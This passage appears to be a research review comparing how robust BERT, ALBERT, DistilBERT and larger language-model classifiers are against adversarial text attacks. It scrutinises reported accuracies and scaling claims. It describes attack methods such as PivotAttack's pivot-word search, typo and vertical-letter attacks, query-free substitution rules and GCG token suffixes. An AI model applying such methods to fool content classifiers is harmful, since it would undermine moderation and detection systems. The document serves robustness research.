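The papers can still be compared on which model scores higher. DistilBERT trails BERT on SST-2 in both, by 1.4 points in its own paper and 2.1 in the later one, so a small real loss is likely. It also trails on the longer IMDB reviews, with 92.82% against 93.46%. That 0.64-point gap amounts to 160 of the 25,000 test reviews, which is too many to attribute to sampling.

DistilBERT loses more on other kinds of task. Its average GLUE score is 77.0 against 79.5 for BERT, hence the claim that it retains 97% of BERT's performance. It loses 4.5 points on MNLI and 9.4 on RTE, which both test whether one sentence follows from another. Sentiment and topic classification, the tasks that attack researchers use most, are among those where DistilBERT loses least.

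ALBERT scores 2.5 points below BERT in the ALBERT paper but matches it in the later one. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference. The 90.3% comes from an ALBERT pretrained on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT. When Lan and colleagues added more pretraining data, the same architecture scored 92.8%, the same as BERT. Chen and colleagues used a public release called albert-base-v2, which is not the model that scored 90.3%. The name "ALBERT-base" specifies an architecture, and copies with different pretraining can differ in accuracy by more than ALBERT and BERT do.

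### A 12.6-point lead for the smaller model

Liang and colleagues list the clean accuracy of the victim models they used to test PivotAttack in 2026. Most of the percentages are unremarkable, but those for the film-review dataset MR are very odd.

| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews) | 96.5 | 93.2 | 96.3 |
| Yahoo (ten topics) | 79.1 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 94.2 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
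| SST-2 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 98.6 |
| MR | 85.0 | 93.0 | 97.6 |

On MR, DistilBERT scores 12.6 points higher than BERT, the model it was distilled from. With 1,000 test sentences, the standard error of that gap is about 1.2 points, so sampling error cannot explain it. A failed fine-tuning run can lower a model's accuracy by many points, but BERT's 85.0% doesn't look like the result of one. Jin and colleagues measured 86.0% for BERT on MR in 2019, so the score that needs explaining is DistilBERT's.

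Another 2026 paper has the same problem with different models. The table below compares accuracies on MR from Jin et al., Liang et al., and Liu et al. (who introduced SEP-Attack).

| Victim | Jin and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 78.0 | 76.5 | 94.6 |
| Recurrent network | 80.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 |
| ALBERT | – | 93.0 | 88.8 |
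| DistilBERT | – | 97.6 | – |

On MR, ALBERT's clean accuracy is 8.0 points higher than BERT's in one 2026 paper and 7.9 points lower in the other. The accuracy of the convolutional network, a 2014 design, differs by 18 points between the two papers. On Yelp, the three papers report similar accuracies for BERT (97.0%, 96.5% and 97.1%), so the discrepancies seem to come from something about MR.

The most likely cause is that some of these classifiers were trained on sentences later used to test them. MR has 10,662 sentences and no standard split into training and test sets, according to *Deep Learning-based Sentiment Classification* (2023), so researchers make their own. Suppose someone else had fine-tuned the DistilBERT that Liang and colleagues attacked, using a random 90% of MR. About 900 of the 1,000 test sentences would then have been in its training data. If it labelled 99% of those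 correctly and 86% of the other 100, its accuracy would be 97.7%.

A classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 would have a similar advantage, because SST-2 reuses MR's sentences with new labels and a new train/test split. Its 6,920 training sentences are about 65% of MR. Under the same assumptions, the classifier would score about 94%, or somewhat less if some of the old and new labels conflict. ALBERT's 93.0% would be consistent with this estimate.

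This is inferred from the scores, and a difference in training recipe remains possible, because Liang and colleagues describe their encoders' architecture but not which trained copies they started from, the learning rate or the number of training passes. Their SST-2 scores raise the same suspicion. BERT-base and DistilBERT both reach 98.6%, whereas a record-setting 2019 ensemble of much larger ALBERT models reached 97.1% on the official test set. An unusually easy sample of sentences is unlikely to explain this, because the two older networks score an ordinary 86.4% and 87.8%. Until someone retrains all the models on the same known split of MR, the 12.6-point gap is not evidence that DistilBERT is the better classifier.

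### What clean accuracy does to an attack result

Such a gap can also distort attack results. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) computes the attack success rate over all tested texts and counts the model's initial errors as successes. By this definition, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 15.0% against the BERT that Liang and colleagues tested on MR and 2.4% against their DistilBERT.

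Liang and colleagues say their metrics are consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues. If they also counted initial errors, the difference in clean accuracy would account for 12.6 points of the 14.0-point gap between PivotAttack's success rates against the two models on MR. A reader who saw only the success rates would conclude that DistilBERT was much harder to fool.

Models with the same after-attack accuracy can differ in robustness if their clean accuracy differs. For example, an attack that reduced both BERT and DistilBERT to 50% accuracy on MR would have overturned 41% of BERT's correct answers and 49% of DistilBERT's.

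Attack results are easier to compare when the models have equal clean accuracy, but that accuracy does not predict the results. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that a model labels correctly. An attack succeeds if changing a few words changes the model's label, and two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how easily this happens.

Liu and colleagues trained two models with the same BERT architecture on AG's News, one normally and one with added adversarial examples made by HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients. The normally trained model had a clean accuracy of 93.0%, only 1.4 points above the other's 91.6%. SEP-Attack overturned 58.8% of the normally trained model's correct answers and 33.3% of the other's, a difference of 25.5 points.

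How much adversarial training helped depended heavily on the attack. Of the nine attacks that Liu and colleagues ran on both copies, six succeeded less often against the adversarially trained BERT and three succeeded slightly more often. TextFooler's success rate fell only from 18.8% to 16.0%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of 500 texts.

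## The same attack tried on several models

Three papers from 2024 to 2026 run the same attack on BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, or do something close to it, and they disagree about which model is hardest to fool. Two of them use direct attacks, in which the attacker queries each victim model while searching for changes to the text, so each model faces texts altered to fool it. Transfer attacks instead test every victim on texts made using some other model, which can produce a different ranking.

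### Three attacks on film reviews

Vitorino, Maia and Praça attacked five sentiment classifiers in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (2024), using sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, the dataset that other papers call MR. They tested BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, along with RoBERTa and XLNet, two transformers from 2019 whose standard versions are about as large as BERT-base.

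The three attacks tested come from the TextAttack toolkit. BERTAttack replaces words with BERT's own predictions. ChecklistAttack uses only replacements from a predefined list. TypoAttack inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and in one example it changed a classification from positive to negative by writing "wlthout" for "without". The table shows the share of texts misclassified and the average number of queries.

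| Victim | BERTAttack | ChecklistAttack | TypoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% (135 queries) | 40% (2) | 50% (381) |
| DistilBERT | 100% (105) | 30% (2) | 50% (355) |
| ALBERT | 90% (99) | 10% (2) | 80% (339) |
| RoBERTa | 80% (105) | 20% (2) | 50% (357) |
| XLNet | 100% (85) | 10% (2) | 90% (363) |

ALBERT was the hardest of the three to fool with either word-level attack and the easiest to fool with typos. The typo results fit the models' tokenizers better than their sizes, although five models are too few to be sure. ALBERT and XLNet, which did worst, both use SentencePiece, and the other three models don't. Vitorino and colleagues describe the typo result in terms of size, with 50% for the bigger BERT and RoBERTa and 80% for the smaller ALBERT. But DistilBERT is also smaller than BERT and scored the same 50%, and XLNet did worse than ALBERT although it isn't small.

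Vitorino and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor the number of texts, so after-attack accuracy is unknown. They also downloaded classifiers already fine-tuned on film reviews, and the training data for some of these may have included the test sentences. The same problem probably inflated other accuracies on MR.

All fifteen rates are multiples of ten, probably because Vitorino and colleagues rounded them to the nearest ten. A sample of only ten texts would also produce such rates, but the other results rule that out. ChecklistAttack changed an average of 1.06 words in the texts it altered for BERT, and an average of whole numbers can round to 1.06 only if it covers at least 16 texts. If the rates were rounded, the true gap between ALBERT's 90% and BERT's 100% could be anywhere from almost zero to 15 points. The gap between the two models on typos would still be at least 20 points.

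### PivotAttack with 100 queries

PivotAttack is much better documented. Liang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 texts per dataset, allowing at most 100 queries per text and showing the attacker only the predicted label.

With so few queries, the attack has to find the important words cheaply. It looks for a *pivot set*, a small group of words that keeps the label in place even when the other words change. For a candidate set $S$, the attack masks other words at random, queries the victim, and estimates

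$$p_S = \text{the probability that the label stays the same when the words in } S \text{ are kept}$$

In the film-review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more reliably than keeping any other single word, but $p_S$ stayed below the threshold of 0.85. Keeping both "great" and "character" raised it above the threshold, so these two words became the pivot set. PivotAttack then replaces the pivot words with near-synonyms.

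Each estimate of $p_S$ takes queries, and a longer text has more candidates. Liang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set is a machine and each query is one pull. The algorithm concentrates its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and may use up to 80 of the 100 queries this way.

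At the chosen settings, the method formally guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 15%, $p_S$ for the selected set is within 0.9 of the best available value. Since $p_S$ lies between 0 and 1, nearly any set would qualify. The search for pivot words helps, but most of the attack's success doesn't depend on it. In a test on the recurrent network, choosing the pivot set at random lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR.

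The success rates that Liang and colleagues publish probably include texts that the model misclassified before the attack. The earlier work whose metrics they follow includes such texts, and every rate they publish is higher than the victim's clean error rate, which is consistent with this interpretation. If so, after-attack accuracy is 100% minus the published rate. To compare victims, the table gives clean accuracy, then after-attack accuracy, and in brackets the share of initially correct answers that PivotAttack overturned, all in percent.

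| Victim | Yelp | Yahoo | MR | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.5 → 90.3 (6.4) | 79.1 → 60.3 (23.8) | 85.0 → 52.5 (38.2) | 94.2 → 84.5 (10.3) | 98.6 → 69.4 (29.6) |
| ALBERT | 93.2 → 88.3 (5.3) | 78.3 → 59.0 (24.6) | 93.0 → 60.6 (34.8) | 93.2 → 84.6 (9.2) | 95.3 → 48.9 (48.7) |
| DistilBERT | 96.3 → 91.4 (5.1) | 78.9 → 62.9 (20.3) | 97.6 → 66.5 (31.9) | 96.1 → 88.3 (8.1) | 98.6 → 67.6 (31.4) |
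| Gemma 3, untrained on the task | 81.7 → 60.2 (26.3) | 19.6 → 11.3 (42.3) | 71.5 → 37.8 (47.1) | 79.7 → 65.1 (18.3) | 61.0 → 45.4 (25.6) |
| Qwen 2.5, untrained on the task | 89.0 → 83.9 (5.7) | 23.7 → 6.5 (72.6) | 79.7 → 55.9 (29.9) | 88.5 → 78.2 (11.6) | 85.3 → 47.4 (44.4) |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 98.3 → 96.1 (2.2) | 64.0 → 53.8 (15.9) | 97.0 → 67.9 (30.0) | 97.1 → 93.5 (3.7) | 95.8 → 70.4 (26.5) |

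DistilBERT did best of the three small encoders on four of the five datasets, and BERT did best on SST-2. The same models do best if the published rates cover only texts that were classified correctly before the attack. But DistilBERT's lead over BERT is small except on MR, where DistilBERT's clean accuracy is suspect. On Yelp, the published rates differ by 1.1 points, or 11 texts in 1,000, which could be due to chance.

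On SST-2, the gap between ALBERT and BERT is too large to be chance. PivotAttack's published success rate was 51.1% against ALBERT and 30.6% against BERT, and each of the seven rival attacks also fooled ALBERT more often, by 13 to 20 points. On MR, however, all eight attacks fooled ALBERT less often than BERT. The two datasets share most of their sentences, so a flaw in ALBERT's design, such as its weight sharing, should have appeared on both. The SST-2 gap is more likely due to the particular trained copies that were attacked.

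Whether initial errors count as successful attacks matters most for the language models. On SST-2, Gemma's published rate of 54.6% is the highest of all eight victims, but Gemma had 39% of the sentences wrong before the attack. PivotAttack overturned only 25.6% of its correct answers, the lowest share of any victim. Qwen's published 93.5% on Yahoo is also mostly initial error, because without training on the task it assigned fewer than a quarter of the questions to the correct topic out of ten. Liang and colleagues take these rates as evidence that language models not trained on the task are highly vulnerable. The corrected figures support that for Gemma on Yelp and Qwen on Yahoo, but not in general.

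These numbers don't measure how well the models would resist an attacker who makes more queries. With access to the model's probabilities and hundreds of queries per review, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' BERT on Yelp to 6.6%, whereas PivotAttack left BERT at 90.3%.

### A defended detector of harmful content

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) report after-attack accuracies of 65.08% for BERT, 63.85% for DistilBERT and 66.42% for ALBERT. The test set is 643 tweets from PHEME, a collection of tweets about news events that journalists labelled as rumour or not.

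The three figures come from versions of a defence system with only one classifier left in each, not from ordinary fine-tuned classifiers. In the full system, built by Chai and colleagues, a language model paraphrases each incoming tweet several times. Five classifiers label the original and all the paraphrases, and a small network sets the weight of each prediction. The researchers trained the whole system on texts altered by three attacks, then tested it with a fourth, ExplainDrive, which uses an explanation tool to find the most influential parts of a text and alters those.

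| Classifier in the defended system | After-attack accuracy, new attack | Success rate, new attack | Success rate, attacks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.08% | 30.67% | 14.88% |
| ALBERT | 66.42% | 30.51% | 17.88% |
| DistilBERT | 63.85% | 31.80% | 18.08% |
| RoBERTa | 69.23% | 26.17% | 14.78% |
| XLNet | 68.77% | 23.05% | 13.56% |

The defence made a large difference. In a separate experiment, ExplainDrive had a success rate of 74.95% against an undefended BERT. But 62.6% of the tweets in PHEME are not rumours, which makes the accuracies less impressive. A program that labelled every tweet "not a rumour" would be nearly as accurate as the defended DistilBERT.

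The gap between ALBERT and DistilBERT is 2.6 points, or about 17 tweets. Chai and colleagues averaged results over 20 repetitions, which reduces the noise from training but not from the small test set. They also describe evaluating every method on a single set of altered tweets. The classifiers may therefore have been tested on tweets altered to attack some other model, which would make this closer to a transfer test than to a direct attack.

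The results omit clean accuracy, and it can't be calculated reliably from the two reported measures. Dividing after-attack accuracy by the share of attacks that failed should give the same clean accuracy for any attack, but for ALBERT it gives 95.6% with the new attack and 94.2% with the earlier ones. The two measures therefore probably don't cover quite the same texts.

The three models rank differently across these studies. DistilBERT resisted PivotAttack best on most datasets but did worst of the three in the defended system. In one study, on a single dataset, ALBERT was the most robust against word replacements from a checklist and the least robust against typos. BERT ranked first or last depending on the attack.

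### A success rate of 93.75% beside two of zero

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report a far larger difference between models. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, but its success rate was 0% against both RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a text-generating model from Google. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are remarkably resilient.

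The success rate of 93.75% is correct arithmetic, since 45 is 93.75% of 48, but an accuracy of 48% is about what random guessing would give on SST-2, which has two labels. A fine-tuned BERT gets about 92% of the dataset's sentences right. One likely explanation is that the classification matrix still had its random starting values because nobody had trained it. Mishandled labels could have the same effect. In either case, TextFooler was overturning answers that were mostly right by luck, so the success rate is not evidence of how robust a working BERT classifier is.

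The sample also seems to have been small. The percentages fit equally well with a test of 100 sentences (48 correct before the attack and 3 after) or 33 sentences (16 correct before and 1 after).

The comparison with RoBERTa is also confounded by a change of task. Gidatkar and colleagues tested BERT on SST-2 but RoBERTa on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, and tested only Flan-T5 on both. The success rate of exactly zero also raises doubts about whether the attack ran properly, because BERTAttack, which they also used, succeeded against RoBERTa on roughly 80% of the film reviews in the study by Vitorino and colleagues.

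### What makes altered texts transfer

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic study of when transfer attacks work. The researchers trained 63 models, mostly recurrent and convolutional networks but also BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on AG's News and MR. For each surrogate model, they attacked 1,000 texts, took 500 of the altered texts that had fooled it, and measured how many of them also fooled other models.

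Some victims are easier to fool than others, so raw transfer rates would be misleading. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained each model twice with different random starting values and used one copy to attack the other. The success rate of this attack is the model's base rate. If a model's base rate is 90% and texts from a different surrogate fool it 70% of the time, changing the surrogate lowers the success rate by 20 points. A second victim with a base rate of 60% might misclassify only 50% of the same texts, but that is a drop of just 10 points.

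They then varied one feature of the surrogate at a time. The table shows the average drop in percentage points for two attacks that replace words with dictionary synonyms. PWWS changes the most important words first, and GA is a genetic algorithm that combines many altered versions of a text and keeps the best.

| What differs between surrogate and victim | AG's News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG's News, GA | MR, GA |
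|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the text is split into units | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Type of network | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, with tokenization first and depth last. The size of the effects depends heavily on the attack, and under GA they are all below 5 points. Yuan and colleagues varied depth only in the older networks, from one layer to six, and didn't test DistilBERT, so the last row doesn't show that a DistilBERT surrogate would serve nearly as well as BERT.

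Adversarial texts also transfer better from the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, than in the other direction. On AG's News, PWWS texts made on the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while those made on LSTMs fooled the BERT family 19.0% of the time. Within the BERT family, the rate was 39.6%. These averages pool the three models, so they don't show which is the best surrogate or the hardest to fool.

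A text altered to fool one model can also fool another, partly because models trained on the same data learn the same accidental associations. In MR's training sentences, "brilliant" appears mostly in positive reviews and "brainy" only in negative ones. A network of any kind that has learned this may change its answer when an attacker replaces one word with the other.

Yuan and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs no queries to the victim. They averaged the outputs of six models, found which word replacements changed the average most, and saved these as fixed rules. When applied to up to 30% of a text's words, the rules fooled BERT on 33.0% of texts from AG's News, compared with 33.2% for PWWS, which used about 178 queries per text. On MR, the rules fooled BERT 58.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% for PWWS. Rules made without any model, using only how often words appear with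 each label in the training set, still fooled BERT 45.1% of the time on MR.

### Ensembles of surrogates

A text that fools only one surrogate may depend on that model's quirks. Attacking several at once favours replacements that exploit something the models share. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, attacks on ensembles transferred better than attacks on single surrogates, though adding models beyond six helped less.

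SEP-Attack also relies on an ensemble of surrogates. On AG's News, it succeeded against the normally trained BERT 58.8% of the time, about three times TextFooler's 18.8%. TextFooler usually succeeds about 80% of the time or more when it can query BERT directly, so a good transfer attack can recover much of what an attacker loses without access to the victim model.

These results don't help rank the three small encoders, because ALBERT appears only as a surrogate and DistilBERT doesn't appear at all. They also depend on which models are in the ensemble. Adding a model closely related to one victim would probably make that victim look weaker than the rest.

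### BERT and ALBERT attacking each other

VertAttack, Rusert's 2024 attack, writes selected words vertically, one letter per line, instead of replacing them with synonyms. People can still read the words, but a classifier receives them broken apart. Rusert made one set of altered AG's News texts against BERT and another against ALBERT, then tested both models on each set. The table shows accuracy after the attack over all tested texts.

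| Texts altered against | Accuracy of BERT | Accuracy of ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.7% | 43.7% |
| ALBERT | 60.2% | 8.0% |

ALBERT does slightly better than BERT under direct attack, with 8.0% against 4.7%, but BERT does better under transfer, with 60.2% against 43.7%. Selective use of these results could therefore support recommending either model.

The transfer gap of 16.5 points may mean that BERT is better at resisting texts altered against another model, or that ALBERT is a poor surrogate and texts altered against it would transfer badly to any model. To tell which, Rusert would have needed to alter texts against a third model and test them on both BERT and ALBERT.

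### AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE, which Wang and colleagues released in 2021, is an adversarial version of part of the GLUE benchmark that serves as a standard test of transfer. They ran many attacks against surrogates based on BERT and RoBERTa, filtered the results, had people check them, and published the remaining texts as a fixed set, so anyone can score a new model without running an attack.

AdvGLUE's fixed set solves some of the problems in the studies above, since every model is tested on the same texts and query limits don't apply. But the test doesn't include a search for the new model's own weaknesses, so a high score means only that the model resists texts that fooled particular surrogates around 2021. The set is also harder for models that resemble those surrogates, which puts BERT and its close relatives at a disadvantage. A model with a different tokenizer or different training data could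 score well on AdvGLUE and still fail quickly under a direct attack.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A direct attack measures how easily a search can find a change that fools the victim, while a transfer attack measures how many of the surrogate's weaknesses the victim shares. Suppose a direct attack fools model A on 90 of 100 texts and model B on 70, so B is harder to fool. If the surrogate in a transfer attack has the same tokenizer as B and similar training, words that fool the surrogate will often fool B too. The transferred texts might succeed 50 times against B and only 20 times against A, which would make A look more robust even though the direct attack fooled it more often.

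Results for direct attacks are relevant to a website that returns a label for every submitted post and sets no limit on attempts, while transfer results are more relevant to one that bans users after a few rejected posts. Neither result is a general measure of robustness.

Neither kind of test can isolate why one model does better than another. ALBERT and RoBERTa each differ from BERT in tokenizer and pretraining, and ALBERT also differs in design. DistilBERT comes closest to a fair comparison because it shares BERT's vocabulary, but it differs in depth and training method. A gap between any two of these models could come from any of these differences or from differences in fine-tuning.

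PivotAttack's results on two versions of Qwen suggest how much training on the task alone can matter. The versions share a tokenizer and pretraining and have almost the same number of parameters, but only one was fine-tuned on the task. On SST-2, the attack overturned 44.4% of correct answers from the version without fine-tuning and 26.5% from the fine-tuned one, a gap nearly as large as the one between ALBERT and BERT on the same dataset. On MR, the rates for the two versions were nearly equal, at 29.9% and 30.0%.

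## Experiments that vary model size

Researchers have a mathematical reason to expect larger models to be harder to fool. Experiments on BERT at several sizes only weakly support this expectation, and some of the published evidence contains errors.

### The capacity argument

Suppose a classifier gives each text $x$ a score $f(x)$, positive for one label and negative for the other. An attack succeeds when a small change to the text pushes the score past zero. How small the change can be depends on how steeply the score varies. The *Lipschitz constant* of $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

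$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. A text with a score of 2 is safe from any change smaller than $2/L$, which is 0.2 if $L$ is 10 and only 0.05 if $L$ is 40.

A model that fits every training label, including the noisy ones, may need a score that changes sharply with small changes in the input. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that avoiding this takes many parameters. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each this closely, its Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its score changes with the input, is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about $nd$.

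The law gives no usable threshold for BERT, because $nd$ depends on how the input is counted. For 10,000 training sentences, $nd$ is 7.7 million if each sentence counts as one vector of 768 numbers, which is below ALBERT-base's parameter count. It is 154 million if each sentence counts as 20 token vectors, which is above BERT-base's. The proof also assumes isoperimetry, a condition on the distribution of inputs that real text may not meet. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a weaker bound of about $\sqrt{n/p}$, under which about 10,000 parameters might be enough. Later work, summarised in *Does Order Matter* (2026), extends the law from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

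All these results are lower bounds. They rule out a smooth fit for models that are too small, but they don't guarantee one for large models. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on training text $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Nothing in this sum depends on what the model does with a slightly reworded $x_i$. Adversarial training replaces each term with the worst loss the trainer can find among altered versions of the text:

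$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{x' \text{ near } x_i} \ell(f(x'), y_i)$$

If capacity is what limits robustness, extra parameters should help mainly under adversarial training. Under ordinary training, they might help or make no difference.

### Small BERTs under attack

Two studies from 2024, which share two authors, attacked BERT at several sizes and concluded that larger versions are more robust. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, fine-tuned four small versions on Emotion, a dataset of short texts with six labels such as joy and fear. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, attacked four versions on SQuAD 1.1, which requires the model to find the answer to a question in a passage. The second study covers a wider range of sizes, although its task isn't text classification.

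| | Tiny | Mini | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Width | 128 | 256 | 512 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 4.4M | 11M | 29M | 41M | 340M |
| Emotion: attack success rate | 99.9% | 9.2% (probably 99.2%) | 98.4% | 97.5% | – |
| SQuAD: exact match after attack | 11.82% | 13.26% | – | 13.31% | 14.25% |
| SQuAD: F1 after attack | 5.67% | 6.35% | – | 6.42% | 7.24% |

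Ni and colleagues' attack randomly chooses how many words to change, which ones, and which synonyms to use. It favours changes that lower the classifier's confidence while preserving the meaning, then tries to restore words it didn't need to change. In one example, replacing "wonderful" with "lovely" in "made a wonderful new friend" lowered the classifier's confidence in the right emotion to 0.8%.

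Their table wrongly gives Mini the same dimensions as Tiny, and Medium the same dimensions as Small. The table above uses the layer counts and widths that Li and colleagues give for Mini and Medium. The 9.2% success rate for Mini is probably a misprint for 99.2%, since otherwise the second-smallest model would be by far the most robust.

Ni and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for each size, but differences in clean accuracy can't plausibly explain why Medium resisted the attack better than Tiny. If their success rate excludes texts that the model misclassified before the attack, it needs no correction. If it includes them, Tiny labelled 0.1% of the texts correctly after the attack and Medium 2.5%. Dividing these figures by clean accuracy could make them equal only if Tiny had started at about 4% or lower, far worse than guessing among six labels. Sampling error is also an unlikely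 explanation, because a rate that rounds to 99.9% requires at least 667 texts.

The gain is still too small to matter much in practice, since the attack fooled Medium on 39 texts out of 40. The attack also had to change slightly more words to fool the larger models, 7.0% for Medium against 5.7% for Tiny, a difference of about a quarter of a word in a 19-word text. The same attack succeeded 97.3% of the time against a DistilBERT that was trained on the same dataset and has about 25 million more parameters than Medium.

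With the corrected dimensions, Small and Medium differ only in depth, and going from four to eight layers lowered the success rate by 0.9 points. Mini and Small differ only in width, and doubling the width lowered the rate by 0.8 points if Mini's true figure is 99.2%. These results don't show that depth matters more than width, and the differences are small enough that fine-tuning each model again with a different seed could change them.

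### A gain that may disappear

The question-answering results have a more serious problem, which is that average F1 is about half as high as exact match for every model in the table. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to the reference answer, while F1 also gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Richard of Normandy" and the model answers "Richard", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.5. An identical answer scores 1 on both, so average F1 can't be lower than exact match on the same answers.

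Swapped column labels would explain the scores in this table, but the same error does not affect every result in the paper. For BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0, Li and colleagues report an F1 of 22.18% and an exact match of 21.5%, and F1 should be the higher of the two. The results for Medium are also suspect because all three scores, including answer similarity, are identical to those for BERT-base elsewhere in the paper. BERT-base has more than twice as many parameters, so one set of scores is probably a copy of the other.

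Even if the exact-match scores are right, they don't show that Large lost a smaller share of its correct answers than Tiny did, because Li and colleagues give a clean score only for BERT-base. Tiny's score after the attack is 17% lower than Large's. If its clean score was also 17% lower, both models kept the same share of their correct answers. A two-layer network probably trails a 24-layer one by more than 17% on reading comprehension, in which case Tiny kept the larger share. The claim that size protects against this attack therefore remains unproven.

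### BERT-large and RoBERTa

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They used TextFooler and A2T, an attack that uses gradients to choose which words to replace. Their attack success rates exclude texts that the models misclassified before the attack, so the rates need no correction.

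They fine-tuned each model either directly on 600 examples of the target task or first on 12,000 examples of one of the other tasks. The second method is the "transfer learning" in the title and is unrelated to transfer attacks. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the three tasks and both attacks.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy, direct training | Attack success, direct training | Attack success, transfer learning |
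|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 74.4 | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 71.9 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 76.1 | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 78.0 | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-2 | 117M | 73.7 | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 74.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 762M | 76.2 | 44.2 | 44.8 |

In the results of Turbal and colleagues, BERT-large was easier to fool than BERT-base on all three tasks, although they write that the initial success rate decreased with size for BERT. The average gap of 2.7 points could be due to chance. Each test set has 1,000 texts, and the models classified about three-quarters of them correctly, so the standard error of the gap is at least about 1.5 points. BERT-large also had lower clean accuracy, perhaps because 600 examples were too few to fine-tune it well.

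Their main conclusion, that transfer learning weakens larger models less, fits the averages better. The attack success rate rose by 6.4 points for BERT-base and 1.6 for BERT-large, and by 7.6 points for the smaller version of RoBERTa and 4.1 for the larger. Part of the difference between the two BERT models is due to BERT-large starting from a higher rate.

Pretraining seems to matter more than size in these results. RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base, but its developers pretrained it for longer on about ten times as much text. After direct training, the attacks succeeded 5.1 points less often against RoBERTa-base than against BERT-base, and the gap between the large versions was 8.6 points. Tripling the size within either family changed the rate by less than 3 points. But RoBERTa also uses a different tokenizer, and it was slightly easier to fool than BERT on gender bias,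 so more pretraining data doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Classifiers made from larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested size much more thoroughly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, published at a 2025 conference). They made classifiers from Pythia language models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 20,000 examples per task and repeated the training with at least three seeds. The Pythia models differ in size but were all pretrained on the same data.

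The attacks add tokens to the text instead of replacing words with synonyms, so the results may not carry over to word-substitution attacks. The strongest attack, GCG, uses gradients to find ten tokens that change the label when appended to a particular text.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models did somewhat better on IMDB but not on spam. The Qwen models varied less in robustness than the Pythia models, which Howe and colleagues attribute partly to the narrower range of sizes and possibly to Qwen's very large pretraining dataset.

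Their adversarial training experiments test the capacity argument more directly. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and clean texts. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation. With enough rounds, GCG's success rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Even the smallest Pythia, which has fewer parameters than ALBERT-base, had enough capacity to resist this attack once it was trained on altered texts.

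Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack changed after training. If the added tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start.

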